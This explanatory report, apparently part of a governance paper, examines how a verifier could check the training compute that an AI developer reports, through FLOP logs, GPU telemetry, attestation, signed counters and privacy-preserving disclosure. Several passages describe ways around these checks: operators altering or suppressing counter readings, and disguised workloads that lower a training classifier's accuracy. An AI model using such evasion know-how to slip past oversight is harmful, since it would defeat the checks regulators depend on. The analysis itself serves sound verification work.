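In *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a way to record lineage automatically. A flexHEG would combine a processor that monitors an AI chip with an enclosure that reveals tampering. In one design, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through a component called the Interlock.

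The Interlock keeps a FLOP log, which lists every chip whose work could have influenced the data now on its own chip, with a count for each. The local count could come from performance counters, from the code of the kernels that the chip runs, or from an estimate based on power use. The log works as follows:

1. The operator turns each chip off and on again, which deletes any stored data.
2. The Interlock creates a new session ID for its chip and sets that session's count to zero. The count rises as the chip works.
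3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the Interlock attaches its entire log.
4. The receiving Interlock adds any sessions that are new to it. If a session is already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

If L₁(s) and L₂(s) are the counts for session s in two logs, the merged log and its total are

L(s) = max(L₁(s), L₂(s)) and total = Σ_s L(s).

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. The logs develop like this:

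| Event | Log on chip A | Log on chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

Chip A's total is 3,000, which is correct. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

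In a real training run, where chips exchange results at every step, this error would grow very quickly. Suppose two chips each do one unit of work between exchanges, and at each exchange add the other's running total to their own. After ten exchanges, each would report 2,046 units, although together they had done 20. Keeping a separate count for each session prevents this, no matter how often the chips communicate.

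Petrie and Aarne allow 16 bytes for a session ID and 12 for its count, so a log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes. They consider this insignificant compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange.

When a message is streamed, a chip may still be calculating the end of it after the Interlock has sent the log. The Interlock would therefore add an allowance for this work in advance and stop the stream if the chip exceeded it. The error from the allowance is fixed and does not accumulate, because the receiving Interlock takes the highest count instead of adding counts together.

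When data leaves the system, it can carry a signed certificate containing the full log. If a developer later combines two pieces of data, the session IDs show which work the two pieces have in common.

The log is designed to overcount rather than undercount, so it includes all work that could have influenced the data, whether or not it did. If a chip answers customers' questions in the morning and trains a model in the afternoon without a restart, the chip's whole count enters the model's log. A developer could avoid this by starting a new session for each job, which would also let the verifier match sessions with scheduler records.

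The log can also undercount work. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that it may miss work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate reasoning for training data. This matters in the EU, where discarded samples count. In the Commission's example of 100 samples cut to ten, the log covers all the work if the chips send all 100 to another chip for scoring and that chip passes on the best ten. If each chip scores its own samples, a chip that produces only rejects might send nothing, and its work would be missing from the log.

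Petrie and Aarne present the FLOP log as a sketch, but a cooperative developer could apply the same merging rule in ordinary software. The special hardware is for verifiers who doubt that the developer kept the log honestly.

### Data from outside

A training run needs data from outside the cluster, and earlier computation may have gone into producing that data. For example, a text file might contain the output of another large model, or a file of numbers might be a partly trained model. If the log treated all such files as having taken no computation, the count would restart from zero each time data left the cluster and came back.

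Petrie and Aarne would therefore have the Interlock record the amount of outside data and its hash, a short string calculated from the data that changes if the data changes. The developer would then have to explain the entry. An auditor could inspect the data, perhaps by sampling it and checking the sources, and sign a statement that the data with that hash was produced by people. The system could admit small amounts without an explanation, as long as it kept a running total.

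Alternatively, the system can require a delay, with the developer showing that the hash already existed some time ago, for instance because it appears in the history of a public blockchain. This does not reveal how much computation went into the data, but it slows down anyone who tries to build a large run from smaller ones. If the system stops each job at 10^26 FLOP and admits outside data only after three months, reaching 10^27 FLOP through a chain of jobs would take at least 30 months. Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds could be enough against jobs that run in parallel.

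A cooperative developer can often do better than either by attaching the certificate from the job that produced the data. But public web pages have no certificates, and some of their text comes from language models. The Commission lets providers leave out publicly accessible synthetic data, since they may be unable to tell it from other public data.

### Where the log and the law disagree

A model's FLOP log includes all the compute that influenced the model, but the law counts only some of it. Distillation produces the largest difference. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a parent model, 10^24 on generating private training data with it, and 3 × 10^24 on training a smaller model on that data. The smaller model's log would total 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but its EU total would be only 4 × 10^24, because the Commission leaves out the parent's training. The verifier can subtract that training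 if the log identifies the sessions involved, but not if the developer has kept only the total.

FLOP counters on a developer's own chips also miss the compute used to generate synthetic data with another company's model. The Pleias project began with 81,264 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which returned 133 million tokens. *It's All Training* lists these calls but leaves them out of the GPU-hours because they ran on Google's hardware. If Gemini used 100 billion parameters per token, generating the answers took about 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the compute estimate for the corpus. But including the calls in a FLOP log would also bring in the compute used to train Gemini. If that was 10^25 FLOP, it would be more than 2,000 times the estimate for the corpus.

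The main danger with merged models is counting shared compute twice. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tunes two copies with 5 × 10^23 each, and averages their weights. Each copy took 6.5 × 10^24 in total, and adding those totals gives 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. Counting the base only once gives the correct figure of 7 × 10^24. The session IDs would show that the two copies share a base.

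A company that fine-tunes another party's model can measure the compute it uses itself, but not the compute that trained the original. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit is 3 × 10^24. A company that used 4 × 10^24 would be over that limit, and the modified model's total would be 1.3 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, although neither company's chips had performed that many operations. To discover this, the second company needs a reliable figure from the first, which a certificate attached to the weights could provide.

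A verifier can add up the FLOP from a run trained across several sites, but collecting the readings is an administrative problem because each site may have its own operator, scheduler and clock. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that the sites may also use different chips. The verifier then has to convert each site's readings to FLOP before adding them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that a run spread over several cloud companies will be hard to recognise unless the companies share information. A cooperative developer can name the companies and authorise them to release the readings. Rahman is concerned with developers who would not do this, and recommends that governments require registration of clusters above set levels of computing power or memory.

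### Training and serving

A correct total for the right chips does not show whether they were training a model or serving it to users. Both jobs consist mainly of matrix multiplications and keep the Tensor Cores equally active. Training takes three times as many operations per token as serving, so a count of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP could come from training the earlier 200-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens or from using it to process 24 trillion tokens for users. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that declares 80 percent of its compute as serving and 20 percent as training, when its entire data centre is working on one training run.

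The number of operations per byte of memory traffic does not reliably distinguish training from inference either. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 inference configurations on one type of H100, and 101 of them (35 percent) fell within the range typical of training. Reading a prompt was almost indistinguishable from training by this measure. Generating an answer was easier to distinguish because memory limits its speed.

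Rahman and Tajdari therefore looked at how readings change over time. They recorded the nine basic NVML signals once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 used trained models, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, including averages, trends and repeating patterns. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classified each window as training or not.

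The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time overall. It detected 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of other work as training. When Rahman and Tajdari built it with data from eight GPU models and tested it on undisguised work on the ninth, its accuracy was at least 99.4 percent. On the hardest disguised workloads, its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent when it had not seen the disguise before.

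Even the 3.1 percent false-positive rate would be a problem in a data centre that mostly serves users. If 5 percent of the windows contained training, about 37 percent of the classifier's alarms would be false. An operator could resolve many of them with the scheduler's records, so the classifier is more useful for checking a declaration than for replacing one.

The tests used single machines with at most eight GPUs, and the largest model Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion parameters. Large training runs use thousands of GPUs that communicate constantly, which may make the runs easier to recognise. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for a similar rhythm in the power use of a whole facility.

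A more basic difficulty is that the legal total includes some work that looks like serving a model. In reinforcement learning, which Rahman and Tajdari do not list among their runs, the chips may spend most of their time generating answers. Two-thirds of the Pleias project's GPU-hours also went to generating text. A perfect classifier would correctly label those hours as inference, so a verifier who counted only training hours would leave them out. Only the lineage record shows whether the generated text went to a customer or was used to train another model.

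### How much a total is worth

In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), Cankaya argues that aggregate figures are the wrong thing to verify. The working draft concerns agreements between rival states, such as the United States and China, and gives examples of rules they might adopt. Developers would have to keep their models' written reasoning open to monitoring, report AI systems during and after training, and deploy only approved systems, even internally. The rules would also forbid some uses, such as covert influence campaigns.

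A model's total training FLOP and the split between training and serving reveal little about compliance with these rules. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies each forward pass, the hardware that ran it and when it ran. The prover would keep this evidence, captured mainly through taps on the data centre's network, and the verifier would check random samples. In principle, the evidence could be used to check compliance with almost any rule.

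Several rules do concern totals, although the objection is correct about rules on conduct. The EU and California already use compute thresholds, and Rahman describes a proposed treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23. For these rules, a total with a reliable lineage is direct evidence. However, Baker and colleagues accept that a limit on training FLOP may not fully capture a goal such as preventing harmful capabilities.

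Total FLOP counts also help check compliance with rules that do not mention FLOP. Detailed evidence about declared work cannot show that the chips did no other work, so a verifier still needs to compare the declared work with everything the chips did. Cankaya's own design includes resource accounting among its defences against hidden workloads. If a rule requires developers to report every large model, a large unexplained count is a reason to ask whether a model went unreported.

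Accounting is much worse at detecting forbidden uses, because many need little computation. A 200-billion-parameter model could write 10 million tokens of propaganda with about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed would finish that in just under three hours, which is far too little computation to notice in the accounts of a 10,000-GPU cluster.

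## What would make a reported reading trustworthy

A verifier who knows which chips worked on a job still has to rely on the readings they report. A cooperative prover does not alter those readings, but on current GPUs it cannot prove this, because every reading passes through software that the prover controls.

### From the chip to the verifier

Suppose the tensor pipe of an H100 is active in 60 percent of cycles over half a minute. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, a guide to the company's monitoring software, a reading on an ordinary server goes from the GPU to the driver, then through NVML and DCGM to a program called an agent, which exports it. The reading also passes through the firmware, the software that runs on the GPU itself, and the network beyond the agent.

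| Step | Who controls it | What the verifier must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Counter circuit | NVIDIA designs it; the prover holds the chip | The circuit counts correctly and nobody has altered the chip |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA writes and signs it | The firmware is genuine and handles the count correctly |
| Driver and NVML | NVIDIA writes them; the prover installs them | The installed copies are NVIDIA's |
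| DCGM and the agent | The prover runs them with administrator rights | The prover collected the right counters and left the results alone |
| Storage and network | The prover, until the data leaves its site | Every record arrives unchanged from the machine it names |
| Collecting server | NVIDIA, or whoever else runs it | The server's owner keeps the records intact |

The firmware is the best protected of these. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that a key fused onto the GPU establishes its identity, and that Secure Boot allows only firmware signed by NVIDIA to run. The hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset. The verifier still has to trust NVIDIA, because the firmware is closed-source and outsiders cannot check how it treats the counters.

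The protection ends at the driver. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that an operator with administrator rights can alter or suppress counter readings on current GPUs, including the H100. If the 60 percent reading were reported as 50, the FLOP total for that half minute would be a sixth too low. The number itself would not reveal the change, because 50 percent is just as ordinary for a training job.

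Readings can also be wrong or missing without any dishonesty. An engineer may switch off a counter, a server's clock may be wrong, or an export may fail overnight. Some protections against fraud would also reveal these errors, which gives a cooperative prover a reason to want those protections.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service

The nearest thing to a deployed reporting system is Fleet Intelligence, a free, optional service that NVIDIA offers to owners and users of its data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA built it to help companies find faults and idle capacity among large numbers of chips. The operator installs an agent on each server, the agent streams readings to NVIDIA's cloud, and the operator views them on a dashboard.

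The agent collects data without changing the machine's settings. NVIDIA (2026) publishes the code under an open-source licence, so a prover can check what leaves its servers and a verifier can check how the agent processes a reading. But the verifier cannot tell from the published code whether a particular server is running an unmodified copy.

According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, an operator enrolls a server in the service by obtaining a token from NVIDIA, which the agent exchanges for a credential that it uses for later exports. The credential shows that the data came from an enrolled sender, not that the data matches what the GPU recorded. At sites without a network connection, the agent can write its data to ordinary text files. A verifier who received such files would have to trust the prover about their contents.

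The operator also chooses what to report. NVIDIA's *Configuration* lists components that the operator can switch on or off. One covers DCGM's profiling counters, which include tensor pipe activity. All components are on by default, but NVIDIA's sample configurations switch this one off. An honest operator who copied a sample could send the verifier months of power and temperature readings without the counter needed to calculate total FLOPs.

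The agent's default export interval of one minute is also too long, since Pedersen and colleagues advised taking a reading at least every 30 seconds. Operators can shorten the interval to one second. Each export covers the previous minute, and the agent retries a failed export at most three times by default, so a long network failure could leave a gap in NVIDIA's records. The server keeps its own copy for 24 hours unless the operator changes the setting.

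NVIDIA's cloud keeps the data for longer. The *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default of 365 days, which the customer can change. A year may be too short to cover a model's full history, since a developer might train on data that another model generated two years earlier.

This arrangement puts a third party, NVIDIA, between the prover and the verifier. A domestic regulator might accept NVIDIA's records, although NVIDIA earns its money from the developers under inspection. A rival state would have more reason to object to an American company holding the evidence. The agent can also send readings to other servers that accept OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data, so a verifier could probably collect them itself.

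### What attestation covers

Fleet Intelligence also checks the integrity of each GPU through attestation, which works as follows:

1. The GPU receives a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
2. The GPU measures its firmware and configuration and signs the results together with the nonce. A chain of certificates connects the signing key to NVIDIA.
3. The agent sends the signed report to NVIDIA's attestation service.
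4. The service compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA created when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The agent runs the check once a day by default and can run it as often as every five minutes. In Fleet Intelligence, only Blackwell and Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's two newest generations, support attestation. The H100 belongs to the older Hopper generation, so its readings arrive without attestation.

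The attestation covers the GPU's firmware and configuration but not the readings. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every claim an attestation result can contain. These include the GPU's model and unique identity, the versions of its driver and start-up firmware, whether the measurements match the reference values, whether Secure Boot is on, and whether debugging facilities are enabled. There is no field for a counter value, a utilisation figure or a clock speed, and the attestation does not cover DCGM or the agent.

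The list refers only to Hopper and its predecessor, Ampere, so applying it to Blackwell and Vera Rubin is an inference. The checking method supports this inference, because the service compares evidence with values fixed in advance, and nobody can set such a value for how busy a chip will be. Fleet Intelligence's dashboard also shows the integrity check and the telemetry on separate tabs. A verifier who saw a pass next to a utilisation graph could easily assume, wrongly, that the pass applied to the graph.

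If a prover lists 10,000 GPUs and all of them pass attestation, the verifier has good evidence that the chips exist, that their listed identities are real, and that each chip was running known firmware when checked. The verifier must still take the prover's word for the reported activity and for the claim that it has no other chips.

### Counters in confidential-computing mode

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have a stronger form of protection called confidential computing. It creates a trusted execution environment, a sealed area spanning the server's main processor and the GPU, which hides a customer's code and data from whoever owns the machine. The GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with the main processor. NVIDIA measured little loss of speed when it ran large language model inference this way on Blackwell Ultra chips.

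Confidential computing makes a verifier's job harder because the GPU disables its performance counters whenever this mode is fully on. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the GPU does this because the counters could let an outsider infer what a program is doing. They do not list individual counters, but tensor pipe activity is the kind of on-chip measurement they describe.

A developer mode keeps the encryption and allows the counters, but NVIDIA warns in its release notes for Hopper that a GPU started in this mode will fail attestation. A prover with H100s therefore cannot offer counters and a passing attestation at the same time. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* also rule out profiling tools such as Nsight in the mode that protects eight Hopper GPUs together. The 2025 white paper covers Hopper and Blackwell, so Vera Rubin may differ.

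Fleet Intelligence does not close the gap either, because its attestation applies only to systems that are not in confidential-computing mode, according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*.

Confidential computing protects a customer from the owner of the machine, whereas verification has to protect an outsider from a large AI developer that may be both customer and owner. NVIDIA does not claim that its confidential computing mode withstands sophisticated physical attacks or denial of service. Both exclusions matter for verification because a prover has unlimited access to its own chips and can always withhold data. Monfared and colleagues add that researchers have already broken the H100's protections at low cost, and that even when the mode works as intended, it does not guarantee an accurate account of the resources used.

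Scale is less of an obstacle to confidential computing than it was. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) repeats an earlier finding that confidential computing does not work across several GPUs, but by August 2025 NVIDIA supported up to eight in one protected virtual machine. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA now advertises protection for a whole 72-GPU Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. A run on 10,000 GPUs would still span 1,250 groups of eight or 139 such racks.

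In principle, a chip could read its counters inside the protected area and release only one signed total a day. That would reveal much less about a program than a reading every second, so it might satisfy both the customer and the verifier. NVIDIA's list of attestation claims has no field for such a total.

### Signed counters and secure logs

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a chip could sign its own readings. The chip would generate a pair of keys and share the public one before any measurement begins. Meters on the chip would then record clock cycles or another sign of activity, ideally within a trusted execution environment, and the chip would sign the result with its private key.

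Anyone with the public key can check the signature to confirm that the reading came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since. The verifier would no longer have to trust the driver, DCGM, the agent or the network to preserve the number. A fault or a dishonest operator could still stop a reading from arriving.

A signature on the count alone would not show when the chip took the reading, or whether other readings are missing. A more useful record would sign several values together:

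record = Sign_k(device ID, boot number, sequence number, nonce, count)

where k is the chip's private key. A break in the sequence numbers reveals a missing record. The nonce provides a time-stamp without a trusted clock, because the chip cannot sign a nonce before the verifier sends it, and the record's arrival sets the latest possible time. The boot number increases whenever the chip restarts.

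Cumulative counters suit this design well because the verifier needs only two signed readings from each chip, one at the start of the run and one at the end, provided that no chip restarts. For a 28-day run on 10,000 chips, that is 20,000 readings, compared with about 806 million if each chip reported every 30 seconds.

Restarts are a problem because NVIDIA's current cumulative counts start over at each reboot. One solution is a counter that nobody can reset, which would keep its total in permanent memory. A simpler one is for the chip to sign its count at regular intervals, with a boot number to show the verifier when it has restarted. The record would then miss any work done between the last signed count and a restart. If a chip signed its count every hour and rebooted without warning every two days, the record would miss an average of half an hour in every 48, or about 1 percent.

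The prover also has to store the records, and a secure log makes later changes visible. Each entry includes a hash of everything before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

where r_i is the i-th record and H is the hash function. Editing or deleting an old record changes every later hash. If the verifier receives the latest hash each day, the prover can keep the log on its own premises but cannot rewrite it unnoticed. Monfared and colleagues note that the H100 has no built-in sealed log. An operator could keep one in ordinary software today, but it would protect readings only after they had passed through the driver and DCGM.

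A signature shows only that a reading is genuine, not which model the work was for. If the count is in cycles, the verifier also needs the number format to convert it to FLOP.

### Meters that resist the chip's owner

Ansari compares three designs for on-chip measurement of computation. The cheapest adapts the performance counters already on the chip. Ansari considers it the weakest against a dishonest operator, because manufacturers designed those counters for debugging and made them accessible through firmware.

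A stronger design is the flexHEG, whose monitoring processor is called a guarantee processor. If someone breaks into its enclosure, the device erases its secret keys or disables the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The guarantee processor could sign FLOP totals and keep the FLOP log. It could use a published security design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which both sides could examine.

Concentrating security in one component makes it easier to protect, but a single flaw could then defeat the whole system. The processor would also have to handle all the traffic between the AI chip and the outside world, and Ansari found no published estimate of how this would affect speed.

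The remaining design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block has a usage allowance that falls as the chip works, and stops part of the chip when the allowance runs out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Having many blocks provides redundancy, but it leaves them exposed, with no single barrier around them. The design also limits computation, which a reporting rule does not require.

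Ansari argues that hardware for governance should be tamper-evident, like the IAEA's safeguards, but need not be tamper-proof. A state could probably open one enclosure given enough time, but it would have to do the same to thousands of chips without leaving a trace on any that inspectors happened to choose. The standard therefore works only if inspectors can examine the chips.

### How soon the protections could exist

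Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. "Near-term" means the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable |
| Attestation built on existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Attestation strong enough for hostile provers | Requires R&D |
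| On-chip FLOP metering | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor | Requires R&D |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that the metering would take another four years to become widespread. The total is five and a half to eight years.

RAND, an American research organisation, is more optimistic about existing counters. According to Ansari's summary, RAND's report on hardware-enabled governance found that the H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory accesses and communication between chips, and that chip makers could adapt them by adding some logic. This may understate the work needed for FLOP, because the counters that can run throughout a job record only active cycles.

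O'Gara and colleagues give no ratings or dates, but they suggest that some mechanisms may need only new firmware or drivers, which would make them much quicker to introduce than new silicon. Their list of unsolved problems includes which measurements to use for compute accounting and how to extend trusted execution environments to training on many GPUs. They think existing management software such as DCGM may be the easiest way for a cooperative operator to report how a cluster is connected, though they doubt that it could enforce limits securely.

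Baker and colleagues treat the chip's built-in security features as one of six largely independent approaches to verification, alongside separate monitoring devices and measures that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They caution that many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the prover. Ansari would use existing counters for domestic regulation of cooperative companies in the near term, and would use guarantee processors for international agreements. Signed counters could be an option between these two. Current GPUs have counters, a device key and firmware that signs reports, so adding a count to the report might require only a firmware update. Only NVIDIA could provide the update, because its GPUs run only its own firmware. The update would prevent a company from editing signed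 readings on its servers, but it would not stop a state that could attack the chip itself.

### Protections for each kind of prover

How much protection a reading needs depends on which of the four cases of cooperation applies. When the prover is honest, signing adds little beyond letting the prover demonstrate its honesty. It also does little against selective declaration, because the readings in that case are already genuine.

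| Prover | What can go wrong with the readings | Protections needed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and accurate | Very little | Ordinary telemetry with the right counters switched on |
| Honest but mistaken | Gaps, wrong settings or an incorrect expected count | Ordinary telemetry, sequence numbers that reveal gaps, and an expected count that the verifier calculates independently |
| Selective | Genuine readings cover only some of the chips or jobs | Attested identities for the chips in the inventory, cumulative counts of all work on each chip, and a search for undeclared chips |
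| Willing to falsify | Readings are altered or withheld | Signed counters that reveal resets, a secure log, and evidence from outside the prover's control; if the prover could attack the chips themselves, also tamper-evident enclosures and inspections |

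## What the prover has to accept

A developer that reports its compute total honestly still has reasons to resist a check. The readings and job descriptions that support the total also reveal information about its models, costs and plans, and collecting them gives outsiders some access to its machines.

### The costs of a check

Monitoring usually starts with software that runs on every server, reads data from the chips and sends it out. The operator's security team has to vet that software and each update, because one flaw could expose the whole cluster. Vetting is easier when the code is open, as it is for the Fleet Intelligence agent. NVIDIA also suggests that operators write sample output to a local file to see what the agent collects. Separate monitoring devices are harder to accept. A tap on the network between chips could capture model weights and training data, so Baker and colleagues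 propose that both sides vet the taps and restrict what they can do.

To set an expected count, the verifier may also need the model's parameter count, layer sizes, context length and number of training tokens, which many leading developers keep secret. A competitor who had these details and the chip-hours could estimate what the model cost. The 28-day run on 10,000 H100s described earlier took 6.74 million chip-hours, which would cost $13.5 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Competitors could also tell from the MFU of 40 percent how efficiently the developer trains.

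For a state, the same records may affect national security. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover some of it. The transparency needed to show compliance could then make a state less secure, or at least lead it to believe that it is. For example, a sudden rise in activity at a military data centre during a crisis might be revealing even if nobody could tell what the chips were calculating.

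Honest provers also risk false accusations. If 1 percent of honest jobs set off an alarm, an honest developer that declares 200 jobs a year has an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Each alarm takes up engineers' time and may delay a release.

Compliance can burden companies that nobody has accused of wrongdoing. In November 2026, the US government introduced rules that require licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the NVIDIA partner International Computer Concepts, said that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The rules concern smuggling and remote access to chips, but compute checks could burden honest companies in the same way.

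### What the readings reveal

Even one utilisation figure a day for a whole cluster shows the scale and timing of the work. A month of steady activity on 10,000 chips suggests a large training run, and a sudden drop suggests that the run has ended and a new model may soon follow.

A FLOP total reveals less about the model's design. By the 6ND rule, a total of 9.6 × 10^24 model FLOP implies that the product of parameters and training tokens is 1.6 × 10^24. A competitor who assumed 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, would infer 283 billion parameters and 5.7 trillion tokens. The true figures in the example were 200 billion and 8 trillion.

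More frequent readings narrow the possibilities. Training repeats similar steps many thousands of times, and several readings a second may show how long each step takes. If a step in the example took 10 seconds, the chips would perform about 4.0 × 10^19 model FLOP per step. This equals 6NB, where N is the parameter count and B is the number of tokens in each step. A competitor who already knew N could work out that each step used about 33 million tokens, a number that developers choose carefully.

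Detailed physical measurements can reveal a model's architecture. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists earlier studies in which observers recovered model architectures and training settings from a GPU's magnetic field or memory traffic. Other studies did the same with power readings, performance counters and timing, using software that ran on the same machine as the model. NVIDIA disables performance counters in its confidential-computing mode because of this kind of risk.

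The observers in those studies were close to the chip or had software on the machine, so their results do not show that a verifier could recover an architecture from 30-second averages of tensor pipe activity. But they are a good reason for a prover to ask which counters the verifier needs and how often it needs to read them.

### Ways to disclose less

A prover can keep much of this information to itself, but most methods make the check weaker or slower.

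| Method | What the verifier receives | What the verifier gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser sampling | Hourly or daily readings | Evidence about the type of work, and exact start and end times |
| Job-level totals | One count for each job | The ability to find out when a gap arose |
| Comparison on the prover's premises | A pass or a fail | The size of the gap |
| Commitment now, samples later | Hashes of the log, then a few of its entries | Early warning, and most of the log |
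| Inspection on site | What inspectors read during a visit | Speed, and the chance to analyse the data again later |

**Coarser sampling** reduces accuracy only slightly if the chips have cumulative counters. If they report percentages instead, the prover would still have to sample every 30 seconds, but it could add up the results itself and release one figure a day. The verifier would then have to rely on the prover's addition, and could no longer distinguish training from serving with a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's, which needs readings every second.

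Job-level totals hide the schedule within a job, but they can also hide mistakes. Suppose engineers interrupt the 28-day run for a day to run an experiment on the whole cluster, and forget to declare it. If the experiment keeps the chips equally busy, the total is 3.6 percent too high. With a standard error of 3 percent and a tolerance of 4.9 percent, the job would pass about two times in three. Daily totals would expose the mistake if the prover also reported how many training steps it completed each day, because one day would have a high FLOP count and no steps.

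Comparison on the prover's premises keeps both the expected count and the readings private. A program that both sides have examined compares the two and releases only whether they agree within a set tolerance. The parties have to fix that tolerance in advance, because a verifier who could repeat the test with different tolerances would learn the size of the gap between the count and the readings. Each answer can halve the range of possible gaps, so ten answers would narrow it about a thousandfold.

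A verifier who sees only that each job passed cannot pool the results of many jobs to find smaller gaps. The program could pool them instead, but the parties would have to agree to this before the first job.

Both sides also have to trust the computer that runs the program. Harack and colleagues propose that the parties jointly verify a data centre and use it for privacy-preserving computations, and that ordinary data centres contain special verification hardware. They think states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, might eventually make a trusted computer unnecessary.

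The prover commits to its log by sending the verifier a hash of each entry when it records the entry. The verifier later chooses some entries at random, which the prover must reveal. Each hash must also include a secret random number, because a utilisation reading has so few possible values that someone could otherwise recover it from the hash by trying them all.

If a fraction f of the entries is wrong and the verifier opens k of them, the chance of finding at least one wrong entry is

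1 − (1 − f)^k.

A log with one entry per chip per day would have 280,000 entries for the 28-day run. If 1 percent were wrong, 300 entries opened at random would include at least one wrong entry with 95 percent probability, and the prover would disclose only about a thousandth of the log. The verifier would still need a way to recognise a wrong entry, such as comparing it with a power record or repeating the work, because the hashes show only that the entry has not changed since the prover committed to it.

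**Inspection on site** has a precedent in nuclear safeguards. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a state can keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as inspectors can return to examine it. Inspectors could likewise examine a compute log on the prover's premises and take away only their conclusions. They would need software to do this, since the 28-day run produces about 806 million readings at 30-second intervals. They might also have to return to answer later questions.

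These methods work well together. A prover could commit to detailed logs every day, release only job totals, and let inspectors read the details on site if a total looked wrong. An honest prover would then disclose little unless there was a discrepancy.

### Trust in the vendor and the H20 dispute

Limiting what the verifier sees does not protect the prover from the chipmaker, which also writes the firmware and may run the reporting service. NVIDIA plans to collect anonymous fault data from all Fleet Intelligence customers to help predict failures. Many operators would welcome that, but a foreign operator might worry more that a vendor able to monitor a chip could also locate it or switch it off.

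On 31 July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a less advanced AI chip sold in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned about remote tracking and shutdown, and demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". It also asked for supporting evidence, according to Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025).

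The regulator's stated grounds came largely from the American debate. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies as mature. The regulator also referred to serious security problems in NVIDIA's chips, but the two points from the American debate concerned what NVIDIA could build and were not evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

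NVIDIA denied the allegation. In its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that secret controls would be a gift to hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip, a US encryption device from 1993 that gave the government a way to read messages and turned out to have serious flaws. The post defended optional monitoring software used "with the user's knowledge and consent", but it contained no technical evidence that a Chinese engineer could check. Such evidence would be hard to provide, because showing that a chip has no hidden function requires examining its design and firmware and confirming that the chips on sale match them.

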